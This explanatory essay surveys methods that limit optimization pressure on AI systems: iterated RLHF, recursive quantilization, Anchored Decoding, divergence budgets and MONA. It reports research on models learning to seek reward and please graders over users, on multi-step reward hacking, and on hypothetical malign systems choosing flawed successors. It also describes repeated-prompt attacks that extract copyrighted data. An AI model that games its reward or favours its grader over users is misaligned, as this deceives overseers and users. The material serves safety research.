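People's tastes may also change as they get used to a model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses this case, in which the score changes along with the model. Preferences can then drift, in addition to the loss of variety, and the identities for a fixed score no longer predict where the process ends. The paper proposes choosing the original data and its share to steer the process towards a better end point.

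### New feedback between rounds

Developers of language models often update the score on purpose. In each round of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the latest model's answers, and developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model against it. If the language model learns to exploit an error in one round's reward model, answers that exploit the error will be among those people compare in the next round.

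In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the human judges and also measured true quality.

In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The reward models' scores also came closer to the judge's, though some over-optimization remained and most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the old reward models or combining their scores was not clearly better than using the newest one, although combining scores did relatively better with larger reward models.

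The starting point for each round made a large difference. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original model, continuing from the previous round's model, and averaging. Averaging sets the new starting weights between the previous starting weights and the weights that training produced from them.

| Starting point | What carries over to the next round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Human comparisons only | Most reliable, with the best true quality for a given divergence |
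| Last model | All changes to the model | Average true quality no higher than zero in rounds three and four |
| Average | Part of the changes | Steady improvement, but still behind restarting |

Continuing from the last model failed even though the reward model was improving. After over-optimizing in the first two rounds, the language model gave much less varied answers, and selecting by a corrected score can't recover good answers that the model no longer produces. Averaging preserved more variety, but it couldn't repair the runs that had over-optimized most. It did better with reward models of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or outperform restarting after more rounds.

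Restarting from the original model each round prevents the density ratios from multiplying. If each round's density ratio is at most C, a model that restarts is still within a factor of C of the original after four rounds, while one that continues could reach C⁴. However, every round has to repeat the work of the earlier ones, and no round can build on an improvement that took several rounds to achieve.

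The experiment is a weaker test of mild optimization because its individual rounds were not mild. A divergence of 200 nats corresponds to a whole-trajectory quantilizer that keeps one answer in 10⁸⁷. The experiment still shows that fresh feedback can outweigh repeated selection, at least when the judge recognizes the errors. The simulated judge always did, since it defined true quality. If real people consistently miss an error, their new comparisons will repeat it, and selection will keep amplifying it as it would with a score that never changed.

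### Selection within a single training run

A reinforcement learning run is a long series of selections. The model writes several answers, an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model writes the next answers. For any given output, the density ratio between the final model and the original is the product of the ratios between successive versions.

Such a run can spread habits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Let s(a) be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω(a) be the answer's density ratio between one version of the model and the next. The change in the trait's frequency is then

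E[ω·s] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely, whatever the reason. For example, if 50% of answers show the trait and an update makes them 2% more likely on average, the trait's frequency rises to 51%. If every update multiplied the odds by the same factor, the frequency would reach 98% after 100 updates.

Soubki and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Even hints that were right half the time were better than guessing among four options, so following them correlated with being right. After 100 updates, models trained with hints of at least 50% accuracy followed nearly every wrong hint in a separate test. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change.

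This is good evidence that many small selections can add up to a near-total change in behaviour. However, the Price equation needs the probabilities from before and after each update, so it can explain how a trait spread but can't predict the next update. Selection also can't create a trait that no available answer displays. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, such a trait stayed at zero, however closely it was associated with quality in principle.

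Selection can also remove useful strategies. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), training can make correct but specialized strategies rarer because it strengthens more generally useful ones.

The advantage of general strategies matters for safety because one of them is trying to please the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

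Training on varied tasks can favor a general habit over tricks that each work in only one task. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of any habit that helps in the current task. A trick that works in only one task starts at 1%, and a general habit of working out what the grader wants starts at one in a million. After 20 rounds on a single task, both have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 20 rounds instead cover 20 different tasks, each with its own trick, the general habit doubles 20 times while each trick doubles only once, so the habit ends up about 50 times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more detailed toy model, similarly concludes that even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant.

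The best evidence from a large model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model that pleases its grader normally behaves like one that serves its users, because the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained models on invented documents stating that the grader preferred one behaviour and the users or developers preferred another. The documents had to cover both preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains that a model taught only that its grader likes a certain style of code might adopt the style because it assumes that users like it too.

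They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

Compounding selection would produce a preference that grows over a run, but other processes could too. Later versions may have been better at acting on what they had read about the grader. The result also comes from a single run, and comparing a few stages can't distinguish a habit whose odds multiply with each update from one that grows at a constant rate. Højmark and colleagues, or others with access to such a run, could settle this by using the Price equation to check whether answers that side with the grader gain probability at each update and whether those gains add up to the observed change.

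## Recursive quantilization: when each selected system sets the terms of the next selection

In the retraining schemes described so far, the systems being selected did not influence how they were scored. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed letting each selected system determine both how the next candidates are scored and which distribution they are drawn from. Demski sketched this *recursive quantilization* in a July 2018 forum post and developed it further in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020).

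A quantilizer needs a base distribution on which its proxy utility is mostly right, and people may not know how to write one down. A computer could learn one from human feedback, but learning is a search for hypotheses that fit the feedback, and a thorough search can find hypotheses that exploit errors in the feedback. Demski proposed quantilizing that search as well. The second quantilizer then needs its own base distribution, which a third has to find, and so on without end.

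To keep this manageable, the 2018 version learns a single distribution and uses it at every level. The system would begin by hardly optimizing and asking people questions. Demski thought the idea fairly hopeless but worth exploring, and worried most about whether people could answer the questions. At the lowest level people judge plans, and one level up they judge whether a distribution contains only plans that the proxy utility scores correctly. At the next level they judge distributions over such distributions, which would probably require much better tools for inspecting AI systems. Demski did not discuss how risk would add up over the levels.

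### One round, then a second

The 2020 version selects among *question-answering systems*, which are programs such as neural networks. Each system can answer ordinary questions, such as how to treat a disease. It can also answer two questions about the selection process: which distribution over systems is safe to select from, and how to score the systems in it.

In the first round, people supply both the base distribution and the score. The score is a literal reading of their feedback, such as the number of a system's answers that match ones they approved. A quantilizer picks systems from the top fraction q. A generative model then learns to produce systems like the selected ones, which is distillation applied to whole systems.

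In the second round, the program draws two systems independently from that model. One supplies a score and the other a base distribution, and a new quantilizer applies the score to the distribution. A second generative model learns to produce the results, and the third round draws its two systems from it. The process continues until another round changes nothing. Demski left open how to choose q, which could stay fixed or come from a third system.

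The score changes because human feedback contains mistakes that a fixed literal reading would repeat. A later system might interpret a comment in context or give less weight to a tired judge's ratings. People can also flag faulty reasoning or suspicious code, and the selected systems should learn to flag the same problems in other systems. The first round still takes all feedback literally, so people can use it to rule out a kind of system and any system that fails to penalize that kind.

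An earlier formal version judged the first generation of systems only by its later consequences. Malign systems in that generation could have chosen innocent-looking successors with deadly flaws and then disappeared from the process, leaving nothing for later feedback to penalize.

### The analogy with iterated amplification

*Iterated amplification*, a training scheme devised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also alternates two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and asking copies of the current model to answer them. The distillation step then trains the next model on the resulting answers. If distillation were perfect, the process would approach an ideal called HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

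*Recursive Quantilizers II* keeps the alternation but uses a quantilizer for the amplification step. The ideal is then a large tree of quantilizers in which each system's judge comes from a separate branch, so no system evaluates itself.

In iterated amplification, a person decides at every stage, which may make the scheme safer but limits it to problems that people know how to break down. Recursive quantilization instead allows any improvement in reasoning that the selected systems approve, and they judge by standards that began with human feedback. Some readers asked whether recursive quantilization could simply be given as advice to the person in HCH. Demski doubted this, because a safe HCH can use only reasoning that people understand.

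### A guarantee about the wrong distribution

Demski warned that repeating the selection seems to worsen the quantilizer's bound on the risk of catastrophe until nothing is left of it.

With a fixed score and base distribution, k rounds could multiply the original risk by at most q^(−k). Even that limit fails in recursive quantilization, because each round's guarantee is relative to a new base distribution. Suppose q is 0.1 and there are three kinds of system. Sound systems propose the original base distribution. Flawed systems do no damage themselves, but propose a distribution in which 20% of systems are dangerous and the rest are sound. Every score ranks dangerous systems first, flawed ones second and sound ones last.

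| | Sound | Flawed | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's base distribution | 95% | 5% | 1 in a million |
| Selected in round 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average base distribution in round 2 | 87.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Selected in round 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Each round keeps its guarantee, since it makes no kind of system more than ten times as likely as in that round's base distribution. But dangerous systems are 500,000 times as common as in the distribution people approved. With a fixed base and score, two rounds could have made them at most 100 times as common. If people had excluded dangerous systems from the approved distribution entirely, the result would be almost the same, and no finite factor would describe the increase because it would be starting from zero.

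The original theorem still limits the total in one sense. Write B₀(s) for the probability of system s in people's distribution, B_s(x) for the probability of system x in the distribution that s proposes, and P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities after each round. If distillation is perfect, then

P₂(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P₁(s)·B_s(x) ≤ (1/q²) · Σ B₀(s)·B_s(x)

where the sums run over all systems s. The score drops out because a quantilizer's bound holds for any score. The last sum describes a process without selection: draw a system at random from people's distribution, ask it for a distribution, and draw a system from that. In the example, this process produces a dangerous system 1% of the time (5% × 20%), so the bound after two selections is 100%.

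The same argument covers k rounds, with a factor of q^(−k). But approving the first distribution as a source of harmless systems isn't enough to use it, because people would have to know what happens when randomly drawn systems propose distributions, systems drawn from those propose further ones, and so on for k rounds.

### Assumptions that would bound the total

Neither of Demski's proposals includes a bound on the total selection over rounds, and there is none in the comments on them. A simple way to get one is to assume that the program rejects any proposed distribution that makes some system more than M times as likely as people's original distribution does. Then no round can make a system more than M/q times as likely as it was at the start. With M = 2 and q = 0.1, the limit is 20, however many rounds there are.

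This rule would give up much of what Demski wanted. A single quantilizer with q = 0.05 has the same limit and does at least as well on any given score. Extra rounds could still improve the score, but they couldn't reach systems that people's distribution almost never produces.

Demski hoped for a different kind of bound, in which the risk added by each round shrinks fast enough for the total to stay negligible. This could happen if each round improves the scores and base distributions, because later rounds should then detect catastrophes that earlier rounds could only guard against by optimizing weakly. Demski did not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

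It would also have to correct old errors. Each selection depends on two systems from the round before, and Demski noted that if either of them supplies a poor enough answer, the result will be poor too. Let r_k be the share of bad systems after round k, s the chance that a bad system among the two leads to a bad result, and e the risk that a round adds when both are sound. While bad systems are rare, approximately

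r_k = 2·s·r_(k−1) + e

If s is 1 and e is one in 100,000, the estimated share of bad systems reaches about 1% after ten rounds and exceeds 100% by the seventeenth. Halving e after every round delays this last point by only one round, because the existing errors keep doubling. But if s is 1/4, the share never exceeds one in 50,000, even if e stays constant.

So the total stays bounded if a bad system spoils the next result less than half the time and e does not grow. This condition is one way to define precisely what Demski calls a *basin of attraction*, a region in which the process corrects small errors instead of amplifying them. The first distribution would have to put the process inside that region with very high probability.

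Christiano has suggested reducing a similar build-up of errors in iterated amplification by having three copies of a system discuss a decision and vote, a step that Demski's scheme lacks. If failures are independent and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the vote cuts a 1% failure rate to about 0.03%.

### Doubts about the starting point

Demski also doubted that people could find a safe enough distribution for even the first round. Suppose one random neural network in a billion fits the feedback and has good values. To find it, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. If ten in a billion have values that are just as coherent but harmful, the bound on the chance of choosing one of those is 1,000%, so the first round has no guarantee. The quantilizer wouldn't necessarily choose a harmful network, though, because Demski assumes that these networks fit the feedback poorly,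 so they should score badly.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests starting from an existing system and sampling only systems close to it, so that harmful changes would have to be rare only among those systems. Similarity of network weights is a poor measure of closeness, because a small change in weights might reverse the system's values. Similarity of answers is a better measure, but one changed answer can still do great damage later, for example by recommending a score that favours such a reversal in the next round. Demski therefore considered also comparing the answers of the systems that each system would select, and of the systems those would select in turn. Adding more generations makes the check stricter but also makes sampling harder.

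Even a good measure of closeness limits only how much changes in each step. One commenter compared the problem to evolution, where organisms can't change arbitrarily within a generation, but little limits where a lineage can end up after many.

Demski also suggested continuing only while each new system is better than all the earlier ones, perhaps on several measures at once, including the safety of its reasoning. A new system might also have to halve the estimated chance of catastrophe. This would give the process a condition for stopping but no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Earlier systems would produce the estimates, and Demski acknowledged that one bad estimate in the chain could be catastrophic.

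### The reviewer's objections

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* questioned whether people can give useful feedback at high levels, where they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that people don't have to comment on every level, because a single network answers questions about all of them, so correcting its judgement at one level should also change its judgement at others. This is plausible for general lessons, such as how to reason about probabilities, but neither Demski nor the reviewer had evidence of how far it would extend.

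The reviewer also worried that early feedback could lock in a bad interpretation of everything that came later. Demski agreed that this could happen in the scheme as described. In an ideal version, training would restart from people's original distribution whenever new feedback arrived, so the first round would always take all the feedback into account. The reviewer still thought the first round could lock in a bad interpretation, and the question remained unresolved. Restarting stops selection from accumulating between runs, as it did in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, but each run still goes through all its rounds.

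Demski and the reviewer disagreed most about whether a method has to work at every level of capability. The reviewer preferred methods whose failures people can notice and repair. For example, an AI could act freely only in situations on an approved list and follow a safe policy everywhere else. People would gradually extend the list. The reviewer expected a fixed way of interpreting feedback to be good enough even for systems well beyond human ability, which could then help design their successors. Demski objected that people might misjudge how capable a system had become, and that a safety argument should give an actual probability instead of "it's probably fine".

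## Anchored Decoding: one divergence budget spent across a whole text

Recursive quantilization does not limit how much selection can build up over its rounds. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit for language models. It restricts how far each token can diverge from a trusted model, so that the divergence of the whole text stays within a budget set in advance.

Anchored Decoding is a method for stopping language models from reproducing copyrighted books. It uses two models. The *safe model* is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and is the base policy. The *risky model* is larger and writes better, but its training data may include copyrighted books, and it can reproduce parts of them. Anchored Decoding follows the risky model as closely as the divergence budget allows.

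Anchored Decoding uses no proxy utility and doesn't search for high scores. But a designer could replace the risky model with one trained hard on a proxy reward, and the safe model with any trusted base policy. The proofs would still hold, because they don't depend on where either model came from.

### Writing one token

Before each token, the program gets the next-token probabilities from both models. If it may use up to k_t nats at token t, it solves

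minimize KL(p ‖ risky), subject to KL(p ‖ safe) ≤ k_t

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

p(token) = safe(token)^(1−w) · risky(token)^w / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and w ranges from 0, where the program copies the safe model, to 1, where it copies the risky one. The program uses the largest w that the limit allows.

Suppose the risky model has memorized a novel and gives the novel's next word a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 1%. Copying the risky model's probabilities would mean a divergence of 4.5 nats from the safe model. With a limit of 0.1 nats, w is about 0.23 and the word gets a probability of 8%. With a limit of 1.5 nats, the probability is 47%.

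If the risky model was trained from the safe model P to maximize a reward r with a KL penalty of strength β, then their geometric mean, with weight w on the risky model, is proportional to P(a)·e^(w·r(a)/β). For a single choice, a stronger penalty of β/w would have produced the same policy. A developer could therefore make an over-optimized model milder without retraining it.

### A running account

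The user chooses a rate of k nats per token and a maximum length of T tokens, which gives a total budget of K = k·T. A fixed limit of k at every token would respect this total, but it would waste budget wherever the two models agree. The program therefore keeps an account and carries unspent budget forward:

k_t = max( 0, t·k − divergence used so far − debt )

The *debt* is a one-time deduction for a suspicious prompt. For each token of the prompt, the program calculates the logarithm of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, counting negative values as zero. It averages the five largest values. A high average suggests the risky model has memorized the text. If the debt is 4 nats and k is 0.1, the safe model writes the first 40 tokens alone. With k = 1.5, it writes only the first two alone.

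The table follows the account for five tokens, with k = 0.1 and a debt of 0.15 nats.

| Token | Budget released so far | Debt plus earlier spending | Available | Cost of copying the risky model | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

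At token 1, the debt forces the program to copy the safe model. At token 4, the models disagree strongly, and the program can use 0.21 nats, whereas a fixed limit would have allowed only 0.10. In total, the program uses 0.33 nats, just under the 0.35 left after subtracting the debt from the budget of 0.5.

The total can never exceed the budget. Let S_t be the divergence spent on the first t tokens. If nothing is available at token t, the program spends nothing and S_t stays the same. Otherwise it spends at most t·k − S_(t−1) − debt, so S_t is at most t·k − debt. This limit rises with every token, so a total that is below it stays below it. After T tokens,

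S_T ≤ max( 0, K − debt ) ≤ K

This is true of every text the program might write, so it is also true of the average over texts. By the chain rule, that average is the KL divergence of the whole text.

At each token, the program counts the average log ratio against its budget, whichever token it then draws. In the example with the novel, it counts 0.1 nats even if it draws the memorized word, which it has made eight times as likely as under the safe model. The log ratio of a particular text can therefore be far above K. In the experiment with the silent teacher, the program instead counted the log ratio of the token it had drawn.

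The account prevents early overspending but lets a program save its budget for later. With k = 0.1, a program that copied the safe model for 199 tokens could spend all 20 nats on the 200th, like the agent that saves its budget for an unprecedented event. Only a fixed limit per token, with no carryover, would rule this out.

### A limit on the density ratio

He and colleagues also give a version that limits the density ratio. Its next-token probabilities are

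p(token) = min( c · risky(token), e^(k_t) · safe(token) )

where c makes them add up to 1. The account now charges for the logarithm of the largest ratio at each token, so no text can become more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. In the example, the memorized word gets at most 1.1% with a limit of 0.1 nats and 4.5% with a limit of 1.5, compared with 8% and 47% under the KL version.

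In a test with one pair of models, this version produced text that was more fluent but less factually accurate, at the same level of protection against copying. He and his colleagues prefer the KL version for copyright because courts judge the overall similarity of two works. For a mild optimizer that might cause rare disasters, the density-ratio version is the better choice.

### What the tests found

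He and colleagues combined three risky models with two safe ones, TinyComma (1.8 billion parameters) and Comma (7 billion). They prompted the models with passages from 16 novels and measured how much of the original continuation each one reproduced. On its own, Llama 3.1 shared a run of 10.7 words with the original on average, compared with 1.7 for TinyComma. They combined six such measures to calculate what share of the gap between the risky and safe models each method closed.

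For all six pairs, Anchored Decoding reached the paper's target of closing 75% of this gap. The table shows the percentage of correct claims in short biographies at each method's best setting that met the target.

| Risky model | Safe model | Safe model alone | Best rival method | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma | 9 | 44 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma | 16 | 49 | 52 |
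| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma | 9 | 37 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma | 16 | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma | 9 | 47 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Comma | 16 | 37 | 56 |

Llama 3.1 alone scored 52, so the protection barely reduced overall accuracy. It did suppress knowledge about obscure people, because the program can't distinguish a rare fact from a memorized sentence. The risky model gives both a much higher probability than the safe model does.

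Running the second model made generation about 1.1 times slower for the first pair in the table. In each of the other pairs, the two models divide text into different tokens, so the program compared their predictions byte by byte. That made generation 1.5 times slower, and calculating the debt delayed the first byte by more than three seconds. The byte version also allows more total divergence for the same k. A token is about four bytes long, so a text that is allowed 20 nats at 0.1 nats per token is allowed 80 at 0.1 nats per byte.

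He et al. also compared the running account with a fixed limit per token and with a lump sum, where the program copies the risky model until the budget is gone. The running account gave the best balance of usefulness and protection. The lump sum did worse even with the same nominal total, probably because copied passages tend to begin near the start of a text, when the full budget is still available. A mild optimizer might face most of the danger late in a task, in which case releasing the budget gradually would help less.

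With k = 1.5, the combination of TinyComma and Llama 3.1 solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama 3.1 alone and 1.8% for TinyComma alone. The budget thus blocked most copying but let through nearly all of a skill that the base policy, TinyComma, lacked. This is encouraging for usefulness but worrying for mild optimization, because if the danger came from such a skill, the same budget would probably let it through too.

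*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL budget for a purpose closer to mild optimization. It trains policies for simulated control tasks using a *critic*, a learned estimate of the reward an action will lead to. Strong optimization can turn small errors in the critic into large errors in the policy, so the method adjusts the strength of optimization during training to stay within the budget. On one robot task, two methods with a fixed strength fell from over 80% success to almost zero, while the budgeted method stayed stable. Over 50 tasks, it succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the best alternative. But the budget covers only the steps that turn random noise into a single action, not a whole episode.

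### How much the guarantee rules out

He and colleagues tested rates from 0.1 to 20 nats per token on texts of up to 200 tokens. The table shows what some budgets allow in the worst case for two events: one that the safe model would produce once in a billion texts, and a long passage to which it gives a probability of e^(−300), or about 1 in 10¹³⁰. The table also includes a rate of 0.01 for comparison.

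| Nats per token | Total budget | One-in-a-billion event, KL version | Same event, density-ratio version | Long passage, KL version | Same passage, density-ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 nats | 11% | 7 in a billion | 0.7% | 1 in 10¹²⁹ |
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 97% | 49% | 6.7% | 1 in 10¹²¹ |
| 1.5 | 300 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 600 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

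Even the strictest rate tested puts almost no limit on how likely the one-in-a-billion event can become. It does limit copying of the long passage, because reproducing 200 tokens requires departing from the safe model repeatedly. A divergence budget is therefore unusually well suited to copyright protection. It is less suited to preventing harmful commands, which can be a few words long and which a trusted model may already produce once in a billion texts.

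At 1.5 nats per token, the theorem would allow the program to recite the long passage every time, yet in practice this rate prevented most copying, so the protection must come from something other than the limit on the total. In one example, given a prompt from the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*, the program wrote new text at 10 nats per token and copied the novel's next words at 15. Reciting 100 tokens to which the safe model gave a probability of one in a thousand each would use only 691 nats, and the lower rate allowed 1,000 nats over 100 tokens. The small budget available at the first token probably prevented the copying. Once the program had begun with a different word, the risky model no longer had a memorized passage to continue.

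### Many prompts

The budget covers one answer, and the next prompt brings a new one. This weakness comes from the standard that Anchored Decoding meets, *near access-freeness*, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its distribution over answers diverges by at most k bits from that of a model that never had access to the work. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

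If the limit applies to the density ratio, it follows that

P(model copies the work) ≤ 2^k · P(model without access copies it)

The model without access should almost never reproduce a long work by accident, so the right-hand side is tiny if k is moderate. For a KL limit, Vyas and colleagues must also assume that the log ratio stays close to its average, and they add to the bound the probability that it strays further.

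In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that this standard does not protect a series of answers, however small k is. The proof compares a model that answers every prompt with a single 0 or 1 to a fair coin, whose flips don't depend on any book. When a user sends the number j, the model is slightly more likely to answer with the jth bit of its training data than with the opposite bit. With k = 0.1 bits, it gives the correct bit 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin.

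As with Taylor's share trades, the harm comes from the whole sequence of answers. One answer reveals almost nothing, but if a user asks about the same bit 4,400 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is about one in a million. By repeating this for every bit, the user can reconstruct the entire training data, even though every answer met the standard.

A more realistic attack also worked. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly sent the same prompt to a protected image generator and kept the picture most similar to a copyrighted one. According to Aloni Cohen, this raised the chance of an infringing picture from 0.4% to 13.6% with an ordinary caption, and from 8.5% to 77.4% with a specially written prompt. The attack applies best-of-n to a model that already has a divergence limit, so the selection adds to the divergence the limit allows. The protection they attacked differed somewhat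 from the published algorithm, and the attacker had to know the target picture.

One remedy is to share a single lifetime budget across all prompts, but 20 nats split among a million conversations leaves 0.00002 nats for each, so the model would hardly differ from its base policy.

### A guarantee for everything the model does later

Aloni Cohen's alternative limits how the model is made instead of what it writes, using *differential privacy*, a standard for algorithms that process sensitive data. An algorithm satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one item of data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, in either direction.

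If the algorithm is the training program and the result is the finished model, nothing users do with the model can weaken the guarantee, because even users who send a million prompts are only examining a result that the algorithm has already produced. For copyright, this requires that each work's protected content appear in no more than one item of the training data. Cohen considers that hopeless for the huge datasets behind general-purpose models but feasible for datasets of tens of thousands of items.

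Quantilizing complete policies, as Carey did in theory, has the same advantage. The factor of 1/q covers every later conversation, as long as nobody selects again.

### When small departures partly cancel

A result from differential privacy also helps with agents that choose step by step. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, whatever happened before, the agent keeps every action's probability between e^(−0.1) and e^0.1 times its probability under the base policy. Each log ratio then lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the total over a sequence is at most 10 nats. The total reaches 10 only if the agent draws an action with a ratio of e^0.1 at every step.

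The average total is much lower. If Q is the agent's distribution at one step and P is the base policy's, then

KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) · ln( Q(a)/P(a) ) ≤ (e^0.1 − 1) · 0.1 ≈ 0.0105

The last inequality holds because each logarithm is at most 0.1 in absolute value and each Q(a) differs from P(a) by at most (e^0.1 − 1)P(a). Over 100 steps, the average is therefore at most about 1.05 nats.

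Individual sequences vary around this average, but large deviations are rare, as they are for the number of heads in many coin tosses. A standard inequality for sums of bounded random steps shows that, except with probability δ, the total exceeds its average by at most

0.1 · √( 2 · 100 · ln(1/δ) )

For a failure probability of one in a million this is 5.26 nats, so the total stays below about 6.3. Researchers in differential privacy call this *advanced composition*. For any event E, it gives

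Q(E) ≤ e^6.3 · P(E) + 0.000001

The factor is about 550, compared with 22,000 for the worst case of 10 nats. An event with a base probability of one in a billion is then limited to about 1.5 in a million instead of 22 in a million. For still rarer events, a designer has to choose a smaller failure probability δ. At one in a trillion, the total is about 8.5 nats, still below 10.

The saving grows with the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps with log ratios within ±0.01, the worst case is 100 nats, but the total stays below 6.3 nats except one time in a million. To keep the total constant, the departure at each step only has to shrink as one over the square root of the number of steps, whereas a strict cap on the density ratio requires it to shrink as one over the number of steps.

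In exchange, the guarantee has an exception that a quantilizer's bound lacks. The one-in-a-million failures could include a catastrophe of any size, so a designer also needs an upper limit on the possible damage.

### Why quantilizers get no such saving

Cancellation happens only if the agent sometimes takes actions that it has made less likely. A quantilizer never does, because it gives rejected actions a probability of zero and all the others, ties aside, the same log ratio of ln(1/q). With q = 0.905, this is 0.1 nats per step, so after 100 steps every sequence the quantilizer can produce has a log ratio of 10 nats, which is both the average and the maximum.

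Best-of-n falls in between. With n = 2, the largest log ratio is 0.69 nats and the average is 0.19.

In each number game, a softer agent could make the top 47.5% of the numbers e^0.1 times as likely and all lower numbers e^(−0.1) times as likely. Its total over 100 games averages 0.5 nats and exceeds about 5.8 nats only once in a million runs. The table compares its gain over the base distribution, in points, with that of quantilizers limited to 5.8 nats. In the last column, the soft agent uses ratios of e^0.01 and e^(−0.01), which gives the same total.

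| Method | 100 games | 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Soft selection in each game | 2.5 | 25 |
| Per-step quantilization | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Whole-trajectory quantilization | about 9 | about 88 |

Over 100 games, the soft agent does slightly worse than the per-step quantilizer. Over 10,000 games, it gains almost nine times as much, because the quantilizer incurs the full penalty at every step. Whole-trajectory quantilization still gains the most, and its limit always holds, but the agent must compare complete sequences before it acts.

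## Rewarding one step at a time: myopic optimization with approval

Quantilizers, KL budgets and soft selection all limit how far an agent can move from its base policy. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind, changes what each step is selected for without setting such a limit (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). The training is "myopic", or short-sighted, in that an early action gains nothing from a payoff that arrives later.

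MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. People can easily miss such a strategy because each step may look harmless, but MONA is meant to work even if they do.

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with everything that follows. For the first action, the credit is

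r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

averaged over what might happen. Here s is the situation, a the action and r the reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. MONA credits the same action with only two terms:

r_I(s₁, a₁) + r_A(s₁, a₁)

Myopic optimization with approval scores each action by adding its immediate reward to an *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look promising to the overseer. The training program splits each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update on those steps.

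Suppose an agent in a factory first mounts a temperature sensor, either on a motor or on a nearby wall, and then chooses the motor's speed. The overseer gives 1 point for mounting the sensor on the motor and 0.8 for the wall, which seems acceptable but slightly less accurate. Normal speed earns 5 points. Full speed ruins the motor, but it earns 8 points if the sensor misses the heat and 2 if the sensor sets off an alarm.

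| Sensor | Speed | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Normal | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Motor | Full | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wall | Normal | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Wall | Full | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning (with γ = 1) maximizes the total, so the agent mounts the sensor on the wall and ruins the motor. Under MONA, the agent compares only 1 with 0.8 at the first step, so it mounts the sensor on the motor. At the second step, it compares 5 with 2 and picks normal speed.

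Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for how its action influences any later situation or reward, whereas ordinary training gives it an incentive to influence all of them. But MONA doesn't detect the trap, so if the overseer had preferred the wall for some innocent reason, such as easier maintenance, the agent would have mounted the sensor there and then chosen full speed.

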